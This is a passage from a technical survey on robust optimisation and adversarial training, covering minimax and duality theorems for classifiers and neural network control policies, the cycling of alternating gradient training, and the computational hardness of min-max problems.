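Neither certificate limits the controller's cost. In the numerical test, the parameter is uniform between 1 and 1.5, and each player picks a number whose size lies between the parameter and twice the parameter. With many scenarios, the controller's choice approaches 1.5 and the adversary's approaches 2, for a cost of 36.6. If a fresh draw gives a parameter of 1.25, both choices are still allowed, so there is no violation. But the adversary can also choose 2.5, which raises the cost to 43.5. The original cost was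 lower because the adversary was limited to moves shared by all scenarios, a smaller set than it would have in any one of them.

An adaptive attacker also breaks the sampling assumption. A violation probability of 1 per cent means that 1 per cent of draws cause a violation, and an attacker who can choose the parameter will choose one of those every time. Against an attacker with limited influence, the certificate still gives a weaker guarantee. If the attacker can multiply the probability of any event by at most 10, the violation probability rises to at most 10 per cent.

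### Known alternatives and unknown errors

Designers often know something about the set's shape. They may have several candidate models, or a model with an uncertain coefficient, and also suspect that all of these are slightly wrong. Hansen and Sargent's 2022 paper treats uncertainty about which candidate is right separately from the suspicion that all of them are wrong. It calls the candidates, each with a few interpretable parameters, structured models, and any other models close to one of them in relative entropy unstructured models.

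The adversary may pick any structured model S from a set 𝒮 for free, and pays only for moving away from it. Stated for costs, the worst case for a fixed policy is

$$\max_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-\theta\min_{S\in\mathcal{S}}H(Q|S)\right\}=\max_{S\in\mathcal{S}}\ \theta\ln\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{C/\theta}\right].$$

The guarantee for every Q still holds, but relative entropy is now measured from the nearest structured model. Suppose the designer in the failure example considers any failure probability from 0.01 to 0.03 plausible. At θ = 0.5, the bound for a true probability of 0.3 falls from 0.420 to 0.319, because the nearest plausible model is closer to the truth than the original reference is. For a true probability of 0.1, the bound rises slightly, from 0.103 to 0.114. Including plausible alternatives helps most when the truth is far from the original reference.

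In a diffusion, the worst-case drift distortion is a structured term, which stays within limits the designer sets for each moment and state, plus (1/θ)σᵀ∇V. Hansen and Sargent want the structured set to be rectangular so that the parameters can vary over time and the Bellman equation still holds. A limit on total relative entropy would not make the set rectangular, so they limit how fast relative entropy can grow at each moment. They use the penalty to handle the unstructured models.

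Separating structured models from unstructured distortions also makes the worst case easier to judge. Hansen and Sargent quote the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its least favourable distribution is reasonable too. A designer can check whether the friction coefficient in the worst structured model is believable, but an unstructured distortion has no such parameter to check.

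For the unstructured part, economists often calibrate θ with detection error probabilities, a method from the earlier work by Anderson, Hansen and Sargent. The designer computes the worst-case measure for a given θ and imagines a statistician who must decide from the available data whether P or that measure produced them. The detection error probability is the average of the statistician's two error rates under the best test. It is one half when the models are indistinguishable and near zero when the data easily separate them. The designer lowers θ only while this probability stays above a threshold such as 0.2.

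In the failure example with P alone, the worst measure at θ = 0.5 raises the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.069. With 20 independent trials, the best test rejects P if any trial fails. It wrongly rejects P 18 per cent of the time and wrongly accepts it 24 per cent of the time, and the average of the two, 0.21, is the detection error probability. With 50 trials this probability falls to 0.11, so a designer who requires at least 0.2 would have to raise θ and accept a weaker adversary.

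This is a sensible way to set θ when the concern is a model error that past data could not reveal. It is poorly suited to changes after deployment, because an attacker's behavior need not be consistent with data collected before the attack. A model that could have been detected from 50 trials is still a threat if it only becomes true on the fifty-first.

### Regularisers as hidden adversaries

Some reinforcement-learning methods are robust to an adversary that nobody trained against. Many of them add a bonus for the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, or a penalty for the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the policy π and a reference policy π₀. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) show that maximising an objective with such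 a term is the same as playing against an adversary who changes the rewards.

For a KL penalty with weight 1/β, the adversary subtracts an amount Δr(s, a) from each reward, subject in each state to

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta\Delta r(s,a)}\le 1.$$

The result follows from the inequality at the start of this discussion with the roles changed. Put π in place of Q, π₀ in place of P, Δr in place of C and 1/β in place of θ. The constraint makes the first term at most zero, so the expected loss of reward in a state is at most 1/β times the relative entropy of π to π₀. The agent's regularised return is therefore a guarantee for every reward function in the adversary's set. The worst perturbation is

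$$\Delta r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

Eysenbach and Levine give an example with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1. With β = 1 and a uniform π₀, the best regularised policy picks the better action with probability 0.731. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both give 1.62 and the agent is indifferent between them. If the agent always took the better action, the adversary could lower the agent's reward to 1.31. Randomising helps because the adversary must spread its changes over the actions, as in matching pennies.

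Eysenbach and Levine interpret the plain entropy bonus differently from Brekelmans and colleagues. Without π₀ in the constraint, the adversary's set excludes the unchanged reward, and the worst perturbation raises every reward. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, and argue in an appendix that a stronger bonus can make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that when the number of actions is fixed, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty to a uniform policy differ only by a constant, so they produce the same policy. Under the KL analysis, that policy withstands some reward decreases, and stronger regularisation enlarges the adversary's set. The KL reading seems more useful, because the odd conclusions come from the constant and not from the agent's behaviour.

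This adversary changes rewards but not transition probabilities. In a state with only one action, the constraint becomes exp(βΔr) ≤ 1, so the adversary cannot lower the reward, but an adversary who controls the transitions could still send the agent to the worst available state. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that regularising the policy accounts only for uncertain rewards. Uncertain transitions require a second term that depends on the value function, because an error in the transitions matters only to the extent that the next states differ in value.

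Eysenbach and Levine's result for changed dynamics is weaker than their result for rewards. The entropy-regularised objective gives a lower bound on the worst-case return only if the agent trains on a pessimistic reward. This reward is the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state. Computing it usually requires knowing the dynamics. The bound covers a set of dynamics defined by a divergence of their own, and they leave open whether that set includes the usual entropy balls.

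In their experiments, the regularised policies nevertheless coped with some changes in dynamics. On a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, they searched numerically for the most damaging displacement of the hole. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularised policy still succeeded, apparently because it had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one. Both failed at larger displacements. Because the search may have missed more damaging displacements, the measured success rates are upper bounds on success against a perfect adversary.

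## Does the minimax theorem hold for adversarially trained classifiers?

An attacker who may move each input a short distance chooses from a set of distributions that is convex and, under mild conditions, compact. This satisfies the minimax theorem's requirements for the attacker. The learner's requirements are harder to meet, because averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a network that behaves like neither. Minimax theorems for classifiers either let the learner choose from a larger set than single networks or assume a convexity that networks lack.

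### Moving inputs and choosing a distribution

The Wasserstein distance of the previous section limits the average distance that probability moves. An attacker on images usually faces a stricter limit, since no single image may change by more than ε. To express this limit, let a coupling of P and Q be a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows P and x′ follows Q. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is the largest distance between x and x′ under the best coupling, ignoring pairs of total probability zero:

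$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ d(x,x').$$

Fix a classifier and a label, and let g(x) be the loss at input x. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[g]=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}g(x')\right].$$

The left side cannot exceed the right, because a suitable coupling keeps x′ within ε of x, so g(x′) is at most the worst loss near x. For the converse, the attacker can move every x to the worst point in its neighbourhood, or to a nearly worst one if no worst point exists. The resulting Q is within ε of P. The attacker cannot change labels, so the argument applies to each label's inputs separately.

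The full proof takes more care, because the set of points within ε of a Borel set need not be Borel, and the right side might then be undefined. Pydi and Jog avoid this problem by assigning probabilities to a somewhat larger collection of sets.

### Two classifiers and a coin

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example that contains a version of matching pennies. An input at 0 has the label −1, and the attacker may move it by at most 1. The learner has two classifiers, with scores f₁(x) = −x − ½ and f₂(x) = x − ½, and predicts +1 when the score is positive. Moving the input to −1 fools only f₁, and moving it to 1 fools only f₂.

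The adversarial risk of a classifier is its error rate under the worst attack. Each of the two classifiers alone has an adversarial risk of 1. If the learner tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the risk falls to ½, as long as the attacker cannot see the result of the toss. An attacker who moves first can also toss a fair coin, which makes either classifier wrong half the time, so the dual value is ½.

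In the full example, this input makes up half of the data. The other half has the label +1, divided equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move all of those inputs to 0, where both classifiers answer −1. The results are then:

| What the learner may choose | Robust value | Dual value |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ or f₂ | 1 | 3/4 |
| Any mixture of f₁ and f₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Any classifier | 1/2 | 1/2 |

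The last row requires no randomization, since a classifier that always predicts −1 has an adversarial risk of ½. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move every input to 0, where the two labels are equally likely. In this example, mixing classifiers and adding new ones both close the gap, but they lead to different values.

### Theorems for mixtures

Meunier and colleagues prove that the minimax and maximin values are equal whenever the learner can choose a probability distribution over classifiers. The theorem enlarges the learner's set of choices because letting the attacker randomise does not change the worst case for a fixed mixture. The loss must be non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. A loss that counts errors meets these conditions if the classifier's score is continuous and a score of zero counts as an error. The classifiers can be neural networks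 because the expected loss is linear in the mixture, however complicated each network is.

A least favourable distribution always exists under these assumptions. An optimal mixture exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. Error counts usually fail the second condition, because a tiny change in the weights can turn an error into a correct answer. For networks, the theorem then guarantees only mixtures whose risk is arbitrarily close to the game's value.

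With a finite list of L classifiers, an optimal mixture does exist, and the worst-case loss is convex in the mixing weights. Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm whose best result in T steps is within

$$2\delta+2M\sqrt{L/T}$$

of the optimum, where M bounds the loss and δ is the error in computing the attack's effect on each classifier. For four classifiers, M = 1 and 10,000 steps, the second term is 0.04. Keeping δ small may be impractical, since finding the worst attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard.

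Their method for training both the networks and the weights is a heuristic. On CIFAR10, it raised accuracy under attack a little over one percentage point above standard adversarial training, and two networks took about four times as long to train as one. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report accuracy under attack of 49.4 per cent for their four-network mixture, 47.6 for a single network and 47.3 for a four-network mixture trained by the earlier heuristic. These gains are much smaller than the one in the coin example, and the theorem doesn't determine how much a mixture should help.

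### Theorems for all classifiers

Pydi and Jog enlarge the learner's set in the other way. With two labels and inputs that are lists of numbers, they let the learner answer +1 on any measurable set of inputs. They prove that the two values are equal and that both players have optimal choices, so the game has a saddle point without a randomised classifier. The usual minimax theorems don't apply, because there is no useful way to average two decision regions. The proof uses a theory that Peter Huber and Volker Strassen developed in 1973 for robust hypothesis tests.

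If the labels are equally common, the value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-D),$$

where D is the smallest probability, over all couplings of the two labels' inputs, that a pair lies more than 2ε apart. The attacker can move any closer pair to its midpoint, where every classifier gets one of the two wrong. In the example above, inputs with different labels are always 1 apart. For ε of at least ½, D is therefore 0 and the value is ½. For any smaller ε, the value is 0, and a classifier that answers +1 whenever |x| exceeds ½ achieves it.

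Because error counts are hard to minimise, networks are trained on smoother substitutes called surrogate losses. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extend the result to losses of the form φ(f(x)) for label +1 and φ(−f(x)) for label −1. φ must be non-negative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous, and must tend to zero for large scores, but it need not be convex. The learner may use any measurable score function, including one with infinite values, and both players again have optimal choices.

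Let P₊ and P₋ be the parts of the data with each label, and Q₊ and Q₋ the same parts after an attack. Frank and Niles-Weed show that a score f\* and an attack (Q₊\*, Q₋\*) are both optimal exactly when two conditions, known as complementary slackness, hold:

- The attack is a worst case for f\*. For label +1 this means
$$\int\varphi(f^*)\,dQ_+^*=\int\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\varphi(f^*(x'))\,dP_+(x),$$
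and the same holds for label −1 with φ(−f\*).
- The score is best for the attacked data. If η\*(x) is the probability of label +1 at x after the attack, then f\*(x) minimises η\*(x)φ(s) + (1 − η\*(x))φ(−s) over s, at almost every x where the attack puts inputs.

The second condition does not restrict f\* at points where the attack puts no inputs, so a best response can be exploitable, as in matching pennies. In the example above, under 0-1 loss, f₁ is a best response to the attack that moves everything to 0. But it violates the first condition, because a different attack raises its risk to 1.

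A nearly optimal surrogate loss also doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal error rate. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, state that, for data with a density, any surrogate that leads to the lowest error rate in ordinary classification also does so under attack. This cannot be right for convex losses such as the logistic loss. Suppose both labels are equally common and uniform on the interval from −ε/2 to ε/2. Let the score be t to the right of zero and −t elsewhere, for a small positive t. The attacker can move every input to the wrong side, so for a surrogate φ the adversarial loss is φ(−t), which approaches the lowest possible value, φ(0), as t shrinks. The error rate under attack stays at 1, while always predicting the same label would give ½. In their minimax paper, Frank and Niles-Weed cite a 2022 result by Meunier and coauthors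 that a family of surrogates used in practice does not guarantee the lowest error rate under attack.

### More than two labels

With three labels, allowing every deterministic classifier no longer guarantees that the minimax theorem holds. Suppose three equally likely inputs, one of each label, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9ε. The attacker can bring any two inputs together at the midpoint of a side, but it can't bring all three together, because the centre is 1.10ε from each corner. A deterministic classifier must choose one label at each midpoint, so it can protect at most one of the three inputs, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3.

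A soft classifier, which gives each label a probability, can achieve an adversarial risk of ½ by giving each of the two labels in each overlap probability ½. The attacker can guarantee the same risk by moving each input to one of its two midpoints at random, so there is no longer a duality gap.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives dual problems for soft classifiers with any number of labels and a broad range of convex losses. Most classification networks minimise one of these losses, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In the triangle, the value for cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The learner's set is again as large as possible, so it contains every network, and the value is a lower bound on any network's adversarial loss.

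For a finite dataset, computing this bound is a finite convex problem. Ignoring attacks that bring many classes together makes the problem easier and still gives a valid bound, though possibly a looser one. If a network's adversarial loss is far above the bound, its architecture or its training could be responsible.

In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study how the saddle point depends on the data. They prove that the robust classifiers and optimal attacks computed from samples converge to those for the full distribution, under conditions that include a sufficiently regular penalty for moving inputs. A hard limit on distance can make the solution unstable. In one example, the attacker can bring inputs of three classes together at one point, but shifting one input outward by 1/n puts it out of reach of the other two. If the classes are equally likely,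 this shift lowers the game's value from 2/3 to 1/3, however large n is. Kim and Kwon describe the game over all soft classifiers as a "toy model" of the game over networks.

### Restricted sets of classifiers

A minimax theorem can also hold without enlarging either player's set. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker with a limit on the average cost of moving probability. The game has a Nash equilibrium if the learner's parameters form a convex set, the loss is convex in those parameters, the loss grows more slowly with distance than the transport cost does, and some permitted distribution keeps the learner's good choices within a compact set. This result can cover linear classifiers with a logistic loss, but not deep networks, because their loss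 is not convex in their weights.

Large networks may still come close to satisfying a minimax theorem, because many losses are convex in the network's output. Averaging the outputs of the networks in a mixture gives a single classifier. By convexity, its loss at every perturbed input is at most the mixture's average loss, so it is at least as robust as the mixture. If, for every mixture, some network in the class comes within α of this average output at every input, and the loss changes by at most M per unit of output, then that network's adversarial loss is at most Mα above the mixture's. If the loss also meets the conditions of Meunier and colleagues, the duality gap for single networks is at most Mα.

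*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* bounds a different duality gap, and the bound has a term of the same form. In that problem, the learner seeks a robust classifier with a required accuracy on unperturbed data, and the dual variable is the multiplier on that requirement rather than the attacker's distribution. The bound also includes errors from using a finite sample.

The argument about averages doesn't extend to error counts, which are not convex in the output, and a small class may not contain anything close to the average. Restricting the class can also mean that minimizing the surrogate loss no longer minimizes errors. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a result by Pranjal Awasthi and coauthors that, for a natural class of linear functions, no surrogate of the usual worst-case form reliably leads to the lowest adversarial error rate. Preetum Nakkiran has proposed that a rigid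 class may also force a tradeoff between robustness and ordinary accuracy. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) supports this view by proving that, with a flexible class, the loss of geometric accuracy is at most of order √ε.

### Do adversarial examples belong to the data?

An image that fools one network often fools others. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that adversarial examples may therefore be a property of the data distribution and not of a specific model. They prove that every optimal attack is a worst case for every optimal classifier, and that some attacks are optimal for all the losses they consider.

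Part of this inference is sound. Let V be the value of the game over all classifiers and Q\* a least favourable distribution. No classifier has an expected loss below V under Q\*, by the definition of the dual value. If a network's adversarial loss is V + δ, its loss under Q\* is between V and V + δ, which is within δ of its loss under the worst attack. Q\* is therefore a nearly worst-case attack on every nearly optimal network.

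But the networks in use may be far from optimal. A person who labels photographs is also a classifier, so V cannot exceed the error rate of people under attack. If people could label 95 per cent of photographs correctly whatever the permitted attack, V would be at most 5 per cent. The best CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 54 per cent under attack, so most of its errors would come from the network, not the data. If V is zero, every permitted distribution is least favourable, including the original data, and the theorem doesn't single out any adversarial examples.

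The least favourable distribution also depends on which classifiers the learner may use. In the example on the line, the best attack against all classifiers moves every input to 0, but against f₁ and f₂ this causes a risk of only 1/2. The best attack against those two moves the inputs at 0 to −1 or 1 with equal probability and causes a risk of 3/4.

In an image classification task, Shafiee and colleagues found that images from a best response to the robust classifier could deceive only the algorithm, while images from the attacker's equilibrium strategy could also deceive a person. This suggests that imperceptible adversarial examples mostly exploit particular models, although adversarial images that really do lie between classes can be attributed to the data. Adversarial examples could then transfer between networks because the networks have similar architectures and training, rather than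 because the classes unavoidably overlap in the data.

### From existence to training

None of these theorems implies that gradient training of one network finds the equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues' theorem requires a mixture of classifiers, and the theorems that optimize over all classifiers allow functions that a given network may be unable to represent. Even if a network can represent the robust classifier, training may not find it.

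Standard adversarial training finds an attack on the current network, updates the weights against that attack, and repeats. Frank and Niles-Weed point out that their theorem suggests optimising the classifier and the attacker's distribution together, which this procedure does not do. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) adds that Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for the weight update, requires a unique worst perturbation, which is too strong an assumption for most real problems. The assumption fails at any equilibrium where the attacker randomises over perturbations of the same input, because those perturbations must be equally damaging. In the coin example, moving the input to −1 or to 1 does equal damage to the even mixture.

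Xie and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised training process that acts on a whole distribution of networks. The process moves each network's weights along the gradient at a rate γ and gives more probability to networks with lower losses. At each moment, the attacker plays an exact best response to the average mixture so far, with a small entropy penalty. The bound on the remaining error after time T includes a term proportional to γT, so γT must tend to zero for the bound to guarantee convergence. But γT also limits how far the gradient can move any network's weights. The convergence therefore comes from reweighting networks that were present at the start, and the initial distribution must cover the entire parameter set, which neither a single network nor a mixture of four does.

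## Why can duality fail for a single neural network policy?

The minimax theorems for classifiers mostly rely on mixtures of networks or on a learner who can choose any function. A single policy network is not a mixture, and it can represent only some functions. Duality can therefore fail to help in three ways. The game may have no saddle point when each player must commit to a single choice. A saddle point may exist but require a policy that the network cannot represent. The network may also be able to represent the robust policy, but training may not find it.

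### Averaging weights does not average policies

Take a network that reads the state x and has two hidden units. Its action is

$$u = v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

With w = (1, −1) and v = (−1, 1), the action is u = −x. Swapping the two hidden units gives w = (−1, 1) and v = (1, −1), which is the same policy. Averaging the two networks' weights sets every weight to zero, so the action becomes u = 0. In the linear-quadratic example, the policy u = −x has an average cost of 0.5 under the reference measure, while u = 0 leaves the state uncontrolled and the cost grows without bound. The weights form a convex set, but the cost is not convex in them, so Sion's theorem does not apply.

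Describing policies by their action probabilities instead of their weights doesn't always help, because the probabilities a network can produce may not form a convex set. Suppose a two-legged robot must put both feet to the left of an obstacle or both to the right. Its network chooses a side for each foot independently, choosing left with probability a for one foot and b for the other. An adversary blocks one side without seeing these choices, and the robot earns 1 if both feet land on the open side.

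The robot earns ab if the right is blocked and (1 − a)(1 − b) if the left is. The smaller of these is at most ¼, so the robust value is ¼. An adversary who commits first does best by blocking each side with equal probability, but the robot can then send both feet left and earn ½, which leaves a gap of ¼. The gap arises because the policy cannot represent, with any choice of a and b, a single coin toss that sends both feet the same way, which would guarantee ½.

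Jerzak, Chandra and Hazra (2026) adopt such a restriction on purpose in *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data*. They model two political parties choosing the attributes of their candidates. Each party draws every attribute independently, which keeps the policy easy to read but prevents the party from fielding moderate insiders half of the time and hardline outsiders the other half. With independent draws at the same odds, a quarter of its candidates would be moderate outsiders. Jerzak and colleagues therefore describe their solutions as restricted equilibria.

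### Drawing an action or drawing a whole policy

A controller can randomise by drawing a new action at every step, or by drawing one deterministic policy before the episode and following it throughout. Suppose a car must steer left twice or right twice to get past an obstacle. If it draws either "always left" or "always right" before it starts, it gets past. If it tosses a coin at each step, it hits the obstacle half of the time. A network that sees the car's position after the first move can avoid this by choosing the first direction at random and then repeating it. More generally, a policy with memory can reproduce any draw over whole policies, as explained earlier for finite lists of models, but a network that sees neither its past actions nor their effects cannot.

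Drawing one policy at random and keeping it throughout the game has a weakness when the adversary can react, because the first few actions can reveal which policy was drawn. Suppose a controller plays ten rounds of matching pennies and tosses a coin once to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". It breaks even on average in the first round, then loses the other nine to an adversary that has seen its first move. If it tosses the coin again before every round, its expected loss is zero.

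Shapiro and Li (2024), in *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, study randomisation at each step. At every stage of their game, the controller chooses a distribution over actions while nature chooses a distribution for the noise, and the state then moves according to a known function. They prove that the two values are equal and that every stage has a saddle point, under these conditions:

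- The sets of possible actions and noise values are compact.
- The costs and the function that moves the state are continuous.
- Nature's set of distributions is convex at every stage and varies continuously with the past noise.

The action set doesn't have to be convex, and the dynamics can be nonlinear. The proof applies Sion's theorem one stage at a time, starting from the last, as for the robust Bellman equation.

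Shapiro and Li also show that, under the same conditions, a controller that could randomise has an optimal deterministic policy if and only if the game without randomisation has a saddle point at every stage and in every state. These saddle points exist if the actions form a convex set, the costs are convex and the next state is linear in the current state and action. One of their examples is a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand.

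Suppose demand lies between zero and one truckload, and a surplus or shortage costs 1 per truckload. A shop with empty shelves that can order any amount should order half a truckload, which limits its cost to ½. Randomising would not lower this worst-case cost. But if the supplier delivers only full trucks, ordering either one or none can cost 1. Choosing between the two with a fair coin reduces the expected cost to ½, whatever the demand is.

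The theorem lets the controller choose its action probabilities separately in every state, while a network's weights tie these choices together. A large network may come close to free choice. Suppose that for every randomised policy that depends only on the state, some network's action probabilities are within total-variation distance α of it in every state. If such policies are enough to attain the robust value and costs lie between 0 and B, the duality gap over T steps is at most

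$$B\left(1-(1-\alpha)^T\right).$$

At α = 0.001 and T = 500, this is 0.39B, because small policy errors add up over an episode, as errors in the transition probabilities do.

### Alternating training

Even without a representation problem, training has to find the saddle point. A well-known early method comes from Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in simulation while a second network applied disturbing forces to its body:

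1. Draw random initial weights for both networks.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run episodes with both networks and update the agent's weights to raise its return, several times over.
3. Hold the agent fixed and update the adversary in the same way. Its reward is the agent's reward multiplied by −1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then keep the final weights.

The agents included a one-legged hopper, whose adversary pushed its foot, and a two-legged "half-cheetah", whose adversary pushed its torso and both feet. In tests without disturbances, the best adversarially trained half-cheetah scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best one trained without an adversary. The walker also did better with adversarial training, while the hopper and the swimmer did slightly worse.

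Pinto and colleagues cite earlier results that the minimax and maximin values of such a game are equal. Those results do not guarantee that the values are equal for the networks used in the paper, which have two hidden layers of 64 units, or that alternating updates converge. Pinto and colleagues also point out that an agent could overfit to a fixed adversary, and that learning becomes unstable when the adversary applies very strong forces.

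Matching pennies shows how alternating training can fail. Suppose the players take turns training, each until it has found a best response to the other. If the adversary shows heads, the controller learns to call heads. The adversary then switches to tails, the controller learns to call tails, and the cycle repeats. Whenever training stops, the controller has a deterministic policy with an exploitability of at least 1. An equal mixture of the policies from one cycle has an exploitability of zero, but the method keeps only the last policy.

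### Circling a saddle point

Smaller updates do not necessarily prevent cycling. Let the controller choose a number x to minimise xy while the adversary chooses y to maximise it. The only saddle point is x = y = 0. With a step size of η, simultaneous gradient steps are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

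At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √1.01, so 1,000 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145. The players spiral outwards solely because the search fails, since the game satisfies every convexity condition and both players can represent the solution exactly.

The table gives results for four versions of the procedure after 1,000 steps from x = 1, y = 0. In the third, the adversary responds to the controller's updated x. In the fourth, each player incurs a penalty of 0.05 times the square of its own number.

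| Updates | Final distance from the saddle point | Distance of the average position |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, step 0.1 | 145 | 1.44 |
| Simultaneous, step 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Alternating, step 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Simultaneous, step 0.1, with penalties | 0.007 | 0.010 |

A smaller step only slows the outward spiral. With alternating updates, the players circle the saddle point at about the same distance, and their average position is very close to it.

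The general explanation uses regret, the difference between a player's average result and the result of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose J is convex in x and concave in y, and the two players' average regrets after T rounds are at most r₁ and r₂. Then the average choices x̄ and ȳ satisfy

$$\max_y J(\bar x,y)-\min_x J(x,\bar y)\ \le\ r_1+r_2.$$

By convexity, the cost of x̄ against any fixed y is at most the average cost of the controller's choices against that y, which is at most r₂ above the average cost of actual play. By the same reasoning for the other player, the cost of any fixed x against ȳ is at most r₁ below the average cost of actual play. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives the inequality.

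A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret tends to zero. If x and y must stay between −1 and 1 in the game xy, gradient steps of a suitable size keep each player's average regret below 2/√T. After 10,000 steps, the left side is therefore at most 0.04. The simultaneous updates in the first row lack this guarantee because x and y can grow without limit.

For networks, the average has to be a mixture of policies, because the proof requires the cost of the average to be no higher than the average of the costs. Averaging weights breaks this requirement, as it did with the two networks that cancelled each other out. Averaging actions can break it too, since the average of steering left and steering right may lead straight into the obstacle. If the controller instead draws one of its past networks at the start of each episode, its expected cost against a fixed measure is exactly the average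 of their costs. This method requires storing many old networks and preventing the adversary from discovering which one is in use.

### What a local solution guarantees

Some games have no saddle point for training to find. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example sin(x + y). Wherever its gradient is zero, the function is at a maximum in both x and y or at a minimum in both, so one of the players can always do better by moving. Without randomisation, the robust value is 1 and the dual value is −1. If both players may randomise, each can choose a point uniformly on the circle, and both values are 0.

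Since the global problem is usually intractable, Jin and colleagues define a local version of its solution. A point (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if two conditions hold:

- y\* is a local maximum of J(x\*, y).
- For every sufficiently small ε, x\* is a local minimum of the worst cost that the adversary can cause within distance ε of y\*.

The definition of a local minimax point accounts for the adversary moving after the controller. With the cost −x² + 5xy − y², the controller could lower the cost by moving away from x = 0 if the adversary stayed at y = 0, so the origin is not a local saddle point. But the adversary can respond with y = x, which raises the cost to 3x², so the origin is a local minimax point.

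Jin and colleagues prove that if the adversary learns much faster than the controller, the stable limits of gradient training are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. At any fixed ratio of learning speeds, training can also converge to points that are neither local minimax nor local maximin. Local minimax points do not always exist, and a global solution need not be one.

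Their example of the last problem is the cost 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The controller's best choice is x = 0, with a worst-case cost of 1. There the adversary has two equally damaging replies, π and −π. If it chooses π, the controller can lower its cost by reducing x, so the global solution isn't even stationary.

Suppose training starts with y near π. The controller moves to x = −1 and the adversary to y ≈ 2.94, where the cost is 0.39. Neither can improve with a small change, so this is a local saddle point and a local minimax point. But the adversary could jump to y ≈ −3.34, which raises the cost to 1.65. Training would therefore give a cost of 0.39 for a policy whose worst-case cost is 1.65, when x = 0 would have guaranteed a cost of at most 1.

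### How hard is the search?

Even finding a local solution can be hard. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) proves that deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard, even for smooth objectives. If the approximation is coarse enough, a local solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game, always have a solution, but no efficient general method for finding one is known.

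Minimisation is much easier than the min-max problem. In the same setting, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, whereas any min-max method that accesses the objective only through queries can need exponentially many.

That paper's hardness result relies on coupled constraints, where one player's choice limits the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that under such constraints, even problems with bilinear objectives, such as xy, can be PPAD-hard. In adversarial training, however, the network's weights usually don't affect which disturbances are allowed.

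*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that finding local solutions is still PPAD-hard under separate constraints, where each variable has its own interval. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove this even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Kalavasis and Patsilinakos (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that even when each player chooses a single number, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in CLS, a class inside PPAD that includes the search for stationary points by gradient descent. A grid search over the two numbers finds a rough answer, so the difficulty is in finding answers with many digits.

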